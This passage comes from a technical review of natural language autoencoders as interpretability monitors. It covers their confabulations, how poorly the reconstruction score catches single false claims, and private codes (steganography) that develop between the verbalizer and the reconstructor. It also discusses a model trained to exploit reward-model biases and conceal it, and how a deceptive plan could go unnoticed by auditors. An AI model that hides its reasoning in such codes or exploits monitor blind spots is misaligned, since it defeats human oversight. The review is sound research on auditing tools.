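| Released, Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Released, Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |
| Retrained, Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 97.6% | 83.7% | 68.3% |
| Retrained, Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 96.2% | 77.8% | 44.2% |
| Retrained, Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% | 96.0% | 81.3% | 41.5% |

An explanation can score well in the first two columns and badly in the others because the questions rarely depend on the invented details.

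The two pairs for Qwen2.5-7B have almost the same classification accuracy and an FVE of about 0.75, but their assertion risks differ by nearly nine points. One difference is the warm start, for which Lek and colleagues used summaries by a Qwen model instead of Claude. They did not isolate its effect.

A single language model made all these judgments, and it may be too strict or too lenient. The source-support judge also skips claims about future text or the model's hidden computation, so the table has no error rate for the claims safety auditors most want to rely on.

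### Starting from false statements

Zhang and Turner trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code and a fifth of the documents, varying only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. With the usual summaries, the NLA reached an FVE of 0.70.

For the main experiment, the researchers told Claude to identify the features a language model would use to predict the next words, and then to write related nonsense in which every statement was false. One source text advertised a workshop in Amsterdam on arpilleras, a Latin American form of textile art. Claude wrote that the craft originated in Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century and listed four required materials, including glue and plastic. Claude didn't follow the instruction perfectly. It nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, in this case "wheat".

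After the warm start, the reconstructor given false summaries reached an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one given the usual summaries. Reinforcement learning then removed almost all of the difference.

To measure accuracy, Zhang and Turner generated explanations for 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims. Opus then scored each claim from 0 to 1 for how true it was of the text. Zhang and Turner told it to give partial credit generously and to skip claims it could not check. They call the result the rate of plausible claims.

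| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's usual summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

If reconstruction strongly favoured true claims, the two pairs should have ended with similar rates of them. Instead, one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other, although their FVE differed by only 0.02. Training made the false pair slightly more accurate but reduced the normal pair's accuracy by almost two-thirds. An auditor who watched only the normal pair's FVE would have seen steady improvement.

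Two further runs show that training does remove some of what the warm start puts in. In the first, Zhang and Turner ended every one of Claude's summaries with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", adapted from the Roman senator Cato the Elder. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence to every explanation, but stopped entirely within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In the second, they asked Claude to weave a love of Carthage into the summaries so that it would be hard to remove. One summary compared the momentum of a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". Only 9 percent of explanations mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and 0.6 percent after 200. At the end, two of 1,000 explanations mentioned it, one of them referring to Carthage College, and neither expressed affection for Carthage.

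Zhang and Turner attribute this to the 150-token limit. A sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor, and like a laboured metaphor, it takes up tokens that the verbalizer could use for something informative.

This eases the worry that an NLA will just repeat the opinions of the model that wrote its summaries. But training removed the Carthage material because it didn't help reconstruction. A false statement that varies with the input can help, so training may not remove it.

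The study covers one small, rather old model. The study's normal pair was much less accurate than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, so the same experiment might turn out better on a larger model. The Opus NLA's FVE was only 0.61, so a higher FVE does not explain its better accuracy.

### Why false text reconstructs so well

One of the two explanations Zhang and Turner offer is that a few true fragments are enough for a good reconstruction, and the rest of the text hardly affects it.

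Explanations from the open-model NLAs usually have three paragraphs, on the type of document, the surrounding text and the last token. *some observations about nla explanations*, a set of experiments with the released pair for Gemma-3-12B, reports that deleting the last paragraph increased the reconstruction error far more than deleting the other two together. Activations at whole words were also easier to reconstruct than those at spaces and punctuation marks, probably because a word reveals more about what the model is processing. Zhang and Turner then trained a pair using only the last paragraph of each Claude summary, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps.

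A few words copied from the text may be enough for much of the reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on Qwen3-8B. Claude quoted the last word correctly even in its false summaries, so the pair that learned from them had that word too.

The figure of 0.7 percent probably understates how much correct material the explanations contained, because a grader who judges a whole claim may give little or no credit for a correct detail within it. For example, one text broke off in the middle of the word "exercise", at "exer". The false pair's explanation correctly gave "exer" as the final fragment, but put it in an invented phrase about an "exerise routine". A reader would still have trouble finding the correct material.

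The other explanation is that the false details Claude invented carry information, because they may have varied with the texts in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn.

An experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B in *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* supports this idea. Training raised the FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, but about 90 percent of the names, numbers and quotations in the explanations had no support in the source text. Replacing these specifics with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and styles but keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. In one case, changing "Bing Maps" to a payment service and Redmond to Austin ruined the reconstruction, while changing the setting from mapping to finance made almost no difference. The gap was larger on Anthropic's released checkpoints, where replacing the specifics lowered the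 FVE by 0.394 and rewriting the topics and styles lowered it by 0.103.

The mostly false specifics thus seem to affect reconstruction more than the more reliable themes do. But the replaced specifics included quotations, and a quotation of the last token is the part most likely to be both true and important, so some of the loss may have come from replacing true quotations. A cleaner test would replace only the names and numbers known to be false and leave the last paragraph unchanged.

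Both mechanisms probably operate, and they affect a reader differently. If the reconstruction relies only on the true fragments, an auditor who has identified them can ignore the false claims. If the false details carry information, the reconstructor can interpret them but the auditor cannot. The false details are replaceable, however. When the same experiment added a reward for specifics that occur in the source, the share of such specifics rose from 0.124 to 0.417 and the FVE did not fall.

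In an informal follow-up to the Carthage experiments, a researcher trained a pair to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing it. After the warm start, the verbalizer quoted badly and the FVE was only 0.19. Reinforcement learning raised the FVE to 0.67, the same as for an ordinary pair trained for comparison, but the verbalizer still did not quote accurately. Given a text about paleo diet recipes, it invented a passage about a paleo cookbook, though the passage ended on the right word. The researcher had not examined the results thoroughly, but they suggest that quite different kinds of text can reach the same score.

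### False of the text, true of the model

Most of these error rates compare explanations with the input text, so they count a claim as wrong even if it is true of the activation. For instance, the Opus 4.6 NLA described a text on Korean historical records as referring to *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The text did not refer to them, but the activation could well have represented that title as a likely continuation.

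Bazzani and Mossing created clear cases of this kind by adding a concept to the model's activations while it read ordinary web pages unrelated to that concept. An explanation that mentioned the concept would have looked like a confabulation to a judge who saw only the page, but it would have correctly described what the researchers had added. Explanations became more accurate about the added concept for most of training, so accuracy improved along with reconstruction for at least one kind of claim about the hidden state.

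Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a less artificial case, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score answers during training. It had also learned to exploit those biases and keep quiet about it. The researchers applied an NLA to nine prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for an omelette recipe. As training progressed, the explanations generally mentioned the biases more often (with an unexplained spike about halfway through), and some named the Oxford study. The model had learned this information, which the prompts did not contain. But the verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so it may have supplied some of the information from its own memory rather than from the activation.

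These cases do not explain most of the false claims. Zhang and Turner's two pairs explained activations from the same frozen model. For a text ending in "exer", from an article about a training method, one pair described marketing for exercise equipment for elderly and disabled people, and the other described a book about designing exercise programmes. Where such accounts conflict, at least one must be wrong about the activation as well as the text, and FVEs of 0.70 and 0.68 are too close to help an auditor much in choosing between them. An activation could hold several candidates for the singer Jonn Hart's real name, but an explanation that asserts three different names as the real one misdescribes that uncertainty.

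The share of false claims about the activation could therefore be lower or higher than the share of false claims about the input text. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit their findings on confabulation to claims about the input, though they accept that such errors raise doubts about the claims nobody can check. A verbalizer that invents quotations might still report a model's intentions correctly, or it might invent intentions more often than quotations, since neither the reconstruction score nor a comparison with the input would expose the invented intentions.

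## Does the score notice a single false claim?

Training curves compare whole explanations, averaged over many activations, but an auditor usually needs to check a single claim. Suppose an NLA's explanation includes the claim that a user is asking about trademark compliance. The auditor needs to know whether the topic is trademarks and not, say, copyright. If swapping one word for the other made the reconstruction clearly worse, the auditor could use the reconstructor to check claims one at a time.

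### Which activation, or which claim?

Denamganaï treats NLA training and human oversight as two different games between a speaker and a listener. The training score involves only one activation and one text, so training doesn't test whether the text would fit another activation just as well, or whether a contrary text would fit this activation.

In oversight, the listener is a person who never sees the activation. They read the explanation and judge which of several candidate accounts are true. These accounts are English statements rather than vectors, and more than one may be true, since "the user has a legal question" and "the user has a question about trademarks" can both hold. The verbalizer has no information about which false accounts the person will consider, so it can't word its explanation to rule them out. Asking whether a single claim is true is a small version of the same game,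 with the claim and its negation as the candidates.

Denamganaï distinguishes identification, which is picking out the right activation, from discrimination, which is telling a true account of an activation from a false account of the same activation. He conjectures that training on reconstruction rewards identification but not discrimination, so an NLA could be perfect at identification while doing no better than chance at discrimination.

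He has not proved this, and he gives weaker and stronger versions of it. The weakest is only that such an NLA can exist, which he expects to be easy to prove. The strongest is that nearly every NLA with the best possible score is like this, which he thinks is probably false. The earlier example of calm and angry users shows why. The safety of the request accounts for half the variance in that example, and under the honest code, changing "safe" to "harmful" turns the reconstruction by 90 degrees, and the score drops sharply.

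### The argument from smoothness

A version of intermediate strength explains why a real NLA might miss a small falsehood:

1. A rival account that falsifies one claim shares almost all its words with the original. In Denamganaï's experiment, the two differed in only 2 to 4 percent of their tokens.
2. Suppose the reconstructor is smooth, meaning that the angle between its outputs for two texts is at most L times w, the fraction of tokens that differ. A small edit then moves the reconstruction only slightly, whether or not it makes a claim false.
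3. The average difference between the two texts' scores is therefore at most CLw, where C is a constant that depends on the geometry of the cosine.
4. The difference also varies between conversations for unrelated reasons. If this variation is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the true account scores higher with a probability of at most ½ + CLw / (σ√(2π)).

If σ stays fixed while w shrinks, the probability that the true account scores higher approaches one half. For instance, with an average advantage of a quarter of σ, the true account scores higher about 60 percent of the time. Accounts of different activations differ in many words at once, so identification can still be nearly perfect under the same limit.

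The argument depends on its fourth step more than it appears to. A ranking depends only on which score is higher, so if the true version always scored even slightly higher, it would rank first every time. Small edits lead to chance results only if the unrelated variation stays large as the edits shrink. But that variation also comes from the edit changing the reconstruction, so it should shrink too if the reconstructor is smooth. The argument makes the conjecture plausible, but only measurement can show how often the true version scores higher.

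### Trademark or copyright?

Denamganaï tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on 40 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. He used the reconstructor as the listener. It turned each candidate account into a vector and chose the account whose vector had the higher cosine with the real activation. This listener has advantages over a human auditor because it has access to the activation and was trained alongside the verbalizer.

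He took the verbalizer's own explanation as the true account. It won all 320 comparisons against explanations of activations from other conversations, eight for each of the 40. He then had another Qwen model write versions of it with one claim falsified and almost everything else unchanged. The original won only 60.2 percent of the time against these, where chance is 50 percent, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations.

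Falsifying two or four claims made no clear difference, perhaps because even these rival accounts changed only one or two words. All three results lay between 56.4 and 64.4 percent. The listener also picked the right activation out of 40 about as often from a rival account (94.9 percent) as from the original (95.0 percent).

In one conversation, the explanation makes nine claims, including that the user's question is about trademark compliance. The rival changes "trademark" to "copyright" and keeps the other eight claims. A light paraphrase changes four words and keeps all nine claims. The table shows how much each kind of edit increases the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation, averaged over conversations. Before any edit, that angle is about 22 degrees.

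| Text given to the reconstructor | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| One word swapped without regard to truth | 0.05° |
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase with every claim kept | 1.78° |
| Explanation of another activation | 23.86° |

A harmless paraphrase lowers the score about thirty times as much as a false claim does. Some of that gap reflects the number of words changed, so the mechanical swap is a fairer comparison. Compared with that swap, making a claim false lowers the score by almost nothing extra.

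The penalty is so small because changing one token moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing 22-degree error. If we treat these angles as distances on a flat map, the new error is √(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06 degrees, an increase of 0.06. Two unrelated directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so an edit whose direction had nothing to do with the truth would increase the error by about this much. If every explanation in a test set contained one such falsehood, an FVE of 0.75 would fall to about 0.749.

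The score may still weakly favor the truth. Denamganaï predicted that fluent falsehoods would be harder to reject than mechanical swaps, but found the opposite. The original beat six kinds of one-word swap between 48.0 and 50.9 percent of the time, so swapping a word at random improved the reconstruction about as often as it harmed it. The original beat fluent falsehoods somewhat more often.

The evidence for this preference is thin. The 95 percent interval for the main result runs from 47.1 to 72.8 percent, which is consistent with no preference or with one that is right nearly three times in four. Denamganaï had predicted that the interval would include 50 percent, but a small sample makes that prediction easy to satisfy. The sample was small partly because a judge model confirmed that the meaning had changed in only 48 percent of the one-claim rivals. Others only replaced a word with a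 near-synonym, such as "benefits" with "advantages".

### Was the original account true?

The 60.2 percent figure depends on the assumption that the verbalizer's explanation was true. Denamganaï says he makes this assumption because he does not know what an activation contains. He checked that the rival's new content was absent from the conversation, but not that the original content was present.

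The assumption looks doubtful for a released Qwen2.5-7B pair. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6 percent of such a pair's assertions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. If the user was asking about patents, "trademark" and "copyright" are both wrong, and even a perfect truth detector would not rate either higher.

The overall figure of 60.2 percent could understate how strongly the score favours true claims. If only a quarter of the altered claims were true to begin with, and the other comparisons were decided by chance, the true version would have to score higher than the altered one 91 percent of the time to produce that figure. The figure could also overstate the preference, because training favours wording that reconstructs well, which may give the original an advantage over a rival even when both are false. The experiment can't separate these effects.

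Denamganaï also argues that his result is an upper bound on what a human monitor could get from the explanation, because his listener works under such favourable conditions. That seems wrong for these comparisons. A person who reads "trademark" in the explanation and has to choose between trademark and copyright will choose trademark, and will be right whenever the explanation is right. The experiment shows how well the reconstruction score can confirm a claim, not how much a reader can learn from it. Lek and colleagues' test with closely matched texts suggests that explanations contain details a language model can use. The reconstruction score may be too insensitive to those details to verify them.

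### Flipping 1,517 claims

Dingeto ran a larger audit on the layer-20 Qwen2.5-7B pair that kitft released. Denamganaï's experiment probably used the same pair, so the two results may not be independent evidence about NLAs in general.

A language model picked the specific claims that seemed most important in the pair's explanations of ordinary web text. Another model then replaced each claim with a false alternative and left the rest of the explanation unchanged, an edit Dingeto calls a flip. The reconstructor read both versions, and Dingeto compared their scores on a scale where 0 is the average match with an unrelated activation and 1 is perfect recovery. The original explanations scored 0.84.

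A claim counts as grounded if flipping it lowers the score by more than a chosen threshold. The threshold must be high enough to exclude random changes. In a control with no real signal, 95 percent of flips changed the score by less than 0.017.

| Threshold | Share of the 1,517 claims that were grounded |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% |

At the middle threshold, only about 32 claims affected the score enough to count. The other 98 percent may be true, but the score would have been nearly the same if they had been different, so it provides almost no evidence for any one of them.

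With an earlier judge model, 68.4 percent of the edits changed only the intended claim. Most of the others also rewrote the surrounding text, which inflated the apparent share of grounded claims about sevenfold. With the judge Dingeto used for the final audit, 99.3 percent of the edits were valid.

Dingeto treats the figure of about 2 percent as a lower bound, because the method has low sensitivity. In a control that used a topic known to be present in the activation, reconstruction recovered the topic only 28 percent of the time. If the flip test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share at the middle threshold would be about 7.5 percent. This estimate is rough, because the test may be better or worse at detecting names and dates than topics.

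Flipping claims one at a time can also miss information that several claims share. If an explanation mentions a trademark, a brand name and a registration office, changing one of these leaves the reconstructor with the other two. When Dingeto masked all the content words, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.04. Replacing all the specifics in an explanation at once also lowered the FVE sharply in the experiment on names, numbers and quotations. The score can therefore depend heavily on the details as a group but very little on almost any one of them, which makes it little help to an auditor who needs to check a single claim.

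### When the fact is not in the activation

The reconstructor can also ignore a detail because the activation never contained it. A name from the start of a long article may have left little trace by the token where the researcher records the activation. In that case, correcting a false name in the explanation would not improve the reconstruction, because the activation doesn't contain the true name.

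Dingeto thinks this accounts for much of the result. Simple classifiers trained on single activations recovered specific facts with about 6 percent accuracy after correcting for chance, compared with about 18 percent for the general subject. The classifiers could have missed facts that the model stores in a more complicated form, but a further test also found little. For 316 false claims, Dingeto applied the model's own output layer to activations at different depths and checked whether the correct word was among its top 50 predictions. The correct word appeared there for 0.6 percent of the claims at the layer the NLA reads and for 10.1 percent at layer 27.

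The false claim goes unnoticed in either case, so an auditor faces the same risk, but the remedy differs. A more sensitive score could help if the activation contains the fact and the score underweights it. If the fact is missing, no comparison with that activation can establish it, and the verbalizer would do better to leave it out. To tell these cases apart, Dingeto also built synthetic texts whose exact contents are known.

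### Deleting a claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a more encouraging result by deleting claims instead of altering them. They used the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model than Qwen2.5-7B, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge which claims about the input text were true. They then removed one claim at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error.

Removing true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than removing false ones. Among the false claims, removing those related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated ones. Both patterns were noisy within individual transcripts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the reconstructor is "only a weak per-claim verifier".

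This result is compatible with the flip audit, because deleting a claim removes more information than altering it. Deleting the claim about trademark compliance may remove any indication that the conversation concerns the law, while changing "trademark" to "copyright" keeps that information. A reconstructor that couldn't distinguish the two topics could therefore still perform worse when the claim is missing.

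Šekrst and Geld argue that the deletion test measures how close a claim is to the context, not whether it is true. True claims about a text tend to be closest to it, followed by related falsehoods and then unrelated ones. Accordingly, removing true claims hurts the reconstruction most, and removing unrelated falsehoods hurts it least. If the test measured truth, they say, related and unrelated falsehoods would score equally badly.

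Closeness is probably the better explanation, but this argument doesn't establish that. A related falsehood usually contains some truth. "The text mentions a Korean king named Jungjong" is false if the king never appears, but it correctly indicates that the text concerns Korean history. A score that increased with partial truth would produce the same order. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a true claim and a false one that are equally close to the context. Rival accounts nearly meet this condition, and the preference for the original over them was weak at best.

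The kind of claim may also matter. In the Opus explanations, claims about general themes were true much more often than claims about details, so removing a true claim often meant removing a theme. A fairer test would compare true and false claims that are equally specific.

Šekrst and Geld add that if the score favoured true claims, the rate of false claims should have fallen during training, but it did not. By contrast, accuracy rose substantially when Bazzani and Mossing had a separate judge reward true claims about the text.

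In the steering experiments, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" altered the model's choices. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept only the direction of the difference between the two reconstructions and scaled it to a strength they chose. An edit can therefore shift the reconstruction in a meaningful direction, and change behaviour once that shift is amplified, even if the original shift was too small to affect the score much.

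### Claims that the transcript cannot settle

All three tests concern claims about the input text, which an auditor with the transcript could check without an NLA. Denamganaï has not yet compared his listener with a model that reads the conversation directly. He notes that if such a model scored almost perfectly, the NLA's failure would look worse, because the task would not require an interpretability tool.

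None of the tests covers claims about what a model believes, plans or intends. Denamganaï suggests that the reconstructor might do better on such claims if the activation encodes an intention more distinctly than an incidental detail from earlier in the conversation. It could also do worse. This probably depends on how much of the variance the intention accounts for. If a plan to deceive the user accounts for very little, an explanation describing an innocent plan could score as well as "copyright" did.

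## Do the two models develop a private code?

Most of the claims in Dingeto's audit were idle, since making them false barely changed the reconstruction. But the reconstructor can also depend on a false claim. Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they can develop a private code, in which wording carries information only to that reconstructor, whatever the words mean in English. Researchers often call this steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. A code can emerge without any intent to hide information, simply because it improves the score.

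### Codes in earlier systems

CycleGAN is a method for training two networks to translate between two kinds of image. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained such a pair to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. The maps had to pass for real ones, and the photograph rebuilt from each map had to match the original. The rebuilt photographs were nearly identical to the originals, even though a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, such as roof colours and tree positions. In one, a pattern of black dots on a white roof came back perfectly, although the map showed only solid grey there.

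The map did contain the dots, in variations too faint to see. When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast, the apparently plain areas showed a fine texture. They then added random noise to the maps. Fine-grained noise of about 1 percent of the brightness range damaged the reconstruction almost as much as far stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the image did little harm. The second network therefore relied mostly on the faint texture and much less on the visible map. It also grew more sensitive to faint signals during training, so both networks contributed to the code.

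Chu and colleagues attribute the code to the fact that photographs contain more information than maps. An NLA has a similar imbalance, because an activation holds more than a short English text can easily express. Text has no faint texture to hide the extra information in, but a writer can still hide it in choices of synonyms, ordering and details that most readers would not notice.

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, trained two networks to communicate using symbols that had no meaning at the start. They showed one network an object with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, 64 possible objects in all. The other network had to find out two of these attributes by asking two one-symbol questions and receiving two one-symbol answers. The networks scored almost perfectly in training in every version of the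 game. But when each network had 64 symbols, the answering network mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers as a code for the whole object. That pair succeeded only 25.6 percent of the time on objects it had not trained on.

Kottur and colleagues cut the answer vocabulary to 12 symbols, one for each possible attribute value, but the language was still unreadable because the meaning of the second answer depended on the first. The symbols acquired stable meanings only after the researchers cut the vocabulary to four symbols and erased the answering network's memory between rounds. One symbol then always meant "blue" in reply to the question about colour, though a person would still need a dictionary to read the language. Testing on new objects can expose a code that only gives each object a serial number, but a consistent language passes that test whichever symbol stands for blue.

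In a game with photographs, the networks did not even need to recognise the objects to succeed. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) showed a sender two photographs and let it send one of 100 symbols to tell a receiver which was the target. They then measured which images each network treated as similar. The sender's and receiver's patterns of similarity correlated at 0.98 with each other but at only 0.33 with the pattern in the image data the networks received. The sender treated two similar photographs of avocados as very different, and a cabin and a telephone as nearly the same.

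Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. The networks still picked the right target 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, so their symbols could not have depended on recognising objects. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that networks can easily win such games by computing a short fingerprint of each image from its low-level details.

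### When the explanation gives away the answer

The closest precedent for NLAs comes from methods whose output people read as an explanation. In these methods, a selector network marks the few parts of an input that supposedly matter, and a predictor network, trained alongside it, has to give the answer from those parts alone. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) tested one such method, L2X, on images of handwritten digits. The predictor identified 96 percent of the digits correctly from a single pixel per image, even though one pixel reveals almost nothing about which digit a person wrote. The selector had classified the digit itself and signalled the result by its choice of pixel.

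The same paper proves that training pushes towards such codes. If the input determines the answer, there are at least as many input features as possible answers, and training penalizes every extra feature selected, then the best-scoring solution never selects more than one feature. The digit images have 784 pixels and ten possible answers, so they easily meet the second condition.

To detect the code, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on images with randomly hidden pixels. It learned what the visible pixels reveal about the digit without learning from the selector's choices. On the pixels L2X selected, the evaluator was right only 11.4 percent of the time, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. It was right 86.7 percent of the time on selections from a method designed to avoid such codes, so it could use informative pixels.

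Radiologists' rankings were consistent with the evaluator's results on a second task, diagnosing an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray. L2X's own predictor was right 75 percent of the time, but the evaluator was right only 54 percent of the time on the same selections, which is close to chance because the two possible answers were about equally common. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 X-rays. L2X came last, with an average rank of 3.57, while the method designed to avoid codes averaged 1.08.

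An evaluator trained on the selector's own output would not have worked. Jethani and colleagues criticise an earlier test that does this, because the new evaluator can learn the code just as the original predictor did. Training an evaluator separately is therefore not enough to make it independent, since its independence also depends on what it learned from.

They also describe how an explanation can mislead a reader without including anything false or irrelevant. Suppose a patient's risk depends on a heart scan if a troponin blood test is abnormal, and on a chest X-ray if it is normal. The selector can mark the heart scan for the first group and the X-ray for the second, and never mark the blood test. The predictor can infer the blood result from which image it receives, but a doctor reading the explanation would not learn that the blood test mattered. Similarly, an NLA's choice of which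 true claims to include could convey information to the reconstructor that the text never mentions.

### Private codes in a toy NLA

Early NLA runs produced garbled text, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to introduce the warm start. That text is the crudest kind of private code, and nobody would mistake it for an explanation, but a code made of fluent sentences is harder to recognise. To find one, researchers need to know what is true of each activation, so Dingeto trained small language models on synthetic stories whose contents he controlled.

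Each story has five slots (name, place, object, activity and ending), which a program fills at random from fixed lists. Dingeto recorded the activation after the name, place and object had appeared but before the activity and ending, so the activation cannot contain the last two. He then trained a toy NLA on these activations, starting with supervised training on correct descriptions of the full stories.

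One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass, and later mentioned juggling and a bead. The toy NLA's description had Mia at the market with a mirror, then painting and finding a shell. This description scored 0.94 on the scale Dingeto used for the released pair. He then replaced each detail in turn with another word from the same list, using a threshold of 0.05 to count the detail as grounded.

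| Slot | In the story | In the explanation | Fall in score when replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 | True, not grounded |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 | False, grounded |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 | False, grounded |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 | False, grounded |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 | False, not grounded |

The reconstruction depended on three false details but not on the one true detail. The word "paint" had the largest effect, even though the activation contains no information about the slot it fills. The word must have given the reconstructor information about something else.

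Comparing the rates of grounded and true claims across a whole test set shows how common this is. If 80 percent of the claims about places are grounded and only 10 percent are true, at least 70 percent must be grounded but false, even if every true claim is grounded. Dingeto found differences of 30 to 80 percentage points between the two rates. Codes appeared in all five standard training runs, three with these stories and two with similar ones set in a marketplace. But the comparison can miss a code, because the two rates are equal if half the claims are true but idle and the other half are false but grounded.

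A false claim can be grounded without being part of a private code. The model may represent markets and forests similarly, so that "market" brings the reconstruction closer to the truth than most other places would. Any competent reader could then make use of the word. To distinguish this case from a private code, Dingeto swapped in an independent reconstructor that had never trained on the pair's explanations. In the slots that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23.

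This drop is hard to attribute to the independent reconstructor simply being worse at reading, because true claims stayed grounded under it. Another reconstructor, trained on descriptions with different sentence structures and a different slot order, gave nearly the same results. The false wording was therefore informative mainly to the reconstructor that had trained with it.

These are the clearest private codes anyone has found in an NLA, but the set-up made them likely. The warm start taught the verbalizer to fill all five slots, including two for which it had no information, so those two could carry something else. The stories also follow a fixed template, so they differ almost only in their details, whereas ordinary texts can largely be told apart by topic and style.

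Missing information in the activations does not fully explain the codes. In the marketplace stories, simple classifiers recovered some details from the activations 55 to 72 percent of the time, but the verbalizer stated those details correctly only 15 to 26 percent of the time.

Dingeto found a similar pattern with real text in Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. At a threshold of 0.02, 48 percent of the words that the explanations attributed to the text were grounded, but only 6 percent were true, so at least 42 percent were grounded and false. A word counted as true only if that exact word occurred in the last 64 tokens, so a close synonym counted as false. Grounding was measured only with the reconstructor that trained with the verbalizer. Ordinary associations between words could explain part of this result, so it is weaker evidence of a private code than the stories provide.

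### Rewording explanations from full-size NLAs

For NLAs trained on full-size language models, researchers have mostly looked for private codes by rewording explanations and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. This is the same idea as adding noise to CycleGAN's maps, and it doesn't require knowing which claims in an explanation are true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their NLAs' explanations, translated them into French, and reordered their bullet points. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. They conclude that the NLAs show little evidence of steganography.

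Two other kinds of rewriting lowered the FVE substantially, and the drop may have grown late in training. One condensed the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reasonably reply that both remove information. But contradictory claims cannot all be true, so if removing them hurts the reconstruction, some of the false ones may have been useful to the reconstructor. It might use them through ordinary associations or a private convention, and rewriting alone cannot show which.

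Denamganaï ran a similar test on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, expecting to find a private dialect. He had another model reword the explanations of 60 conversations while keeping every claim. He then measured the angle between the reconstructions from the original and reworded explanations, as a percentage of the angle between the original reconstruction and one for a different conversation. The median was 2.1 percent. Accuracy at retrieving the right activation from 40 candidates stayed at 91.7 percent.

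Some dependence on wording remained. Denamganaï compared the outside model's replacements with the verbalizer's own alternative words at the same amount of rewording. The outside model's did more damage, by about 7 percentage points, though that difference is only about twice its standard error. About three of the 60 rewordings (5 percent) also moved the reconstruction more than a quarter of the way to another conversation's, even though a judge model had confirmed that they kept the meaning. Denamganaï could not tell from the text which rewordings would do this, so a human monitor could not either.

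Dingeto tested what was probably the same released pair on web text. The table gives the reconstruction score on his scale after each change.

| Change to the explanation | Score | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Function words such as "the" and "of" masked | 0.72 | 85% |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 | 83% |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 | 37% |

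In Denamganaï's test, shuffling the words moved the reconstruction by 15.2 percent of the distance to another conversation's reconstruction. The two researchers used different texts and scales, so their percentages are not comparable, but in both tests shuffling did roughly six or seven times as much damage as paraphrasing.

Denamganaï infers that any convention the two models share lies in word order, not word choice. But word order matters in ordinary English too. Shuffling the words of "Alice lent Bob a book" would keep any reader from knowing who lent it, even one with no private conventions. Damage from shuffling is therefore poor evidence of a code. A better test would reorder words or sentences without changing the meaning. Anthropic did this with bullet points, and it caused little damage.

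A more serious problem with the paraphrase test is that paraphrases usually keep names, numbers and quotations. Denamganaï had his rewriting model keep quotations word for word, and a French translation would normally keep a name like Kristopher Ellis. These specifics are often false, yet the reconstruction depends heavily on them as a group. If the two models use certain invented names or quotations as signals, a paraphrase will preserve them.

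Denamganaï did the rewording with a Qwen model that had the same pretraining as the verbalizer and reconstructor. Any associations that all three learned in pretraining, but that a person would not share, could therefore survive the rewording.

### Codes that survive a paraphrase

Denamganaï describes the reconstructor's score for a text c and an activation h as the sum of two parts:

score(c, h) = g(m(c), h) + e(c, h)

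Here m(c) is the meaning of the text, g is the reconstructor's response to that meaning, and e is its response to the particular wording. A paraphrase changes e but not m(c). If paraphrases hardly change the score, e must be small and the score must depend mostly on meaning.

This inference is fair, but it does not show that g treats each meaning correctly. The inverted code, in which "angry" describes a calm user, has a very abnormal g but can still have an e of zero and pass the test. Denamganaï's result therefore makes private conventions in wording unlikely for most explanations, but it does not establish his broader conclusion that the pair has no private conventions.

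Ordinary confabulation also passes the paraphrase test. If a false claim doesn't affect the reconstruction, a paraphrase of it probably won't either. The next table shows the expected test results for different ways of using text.

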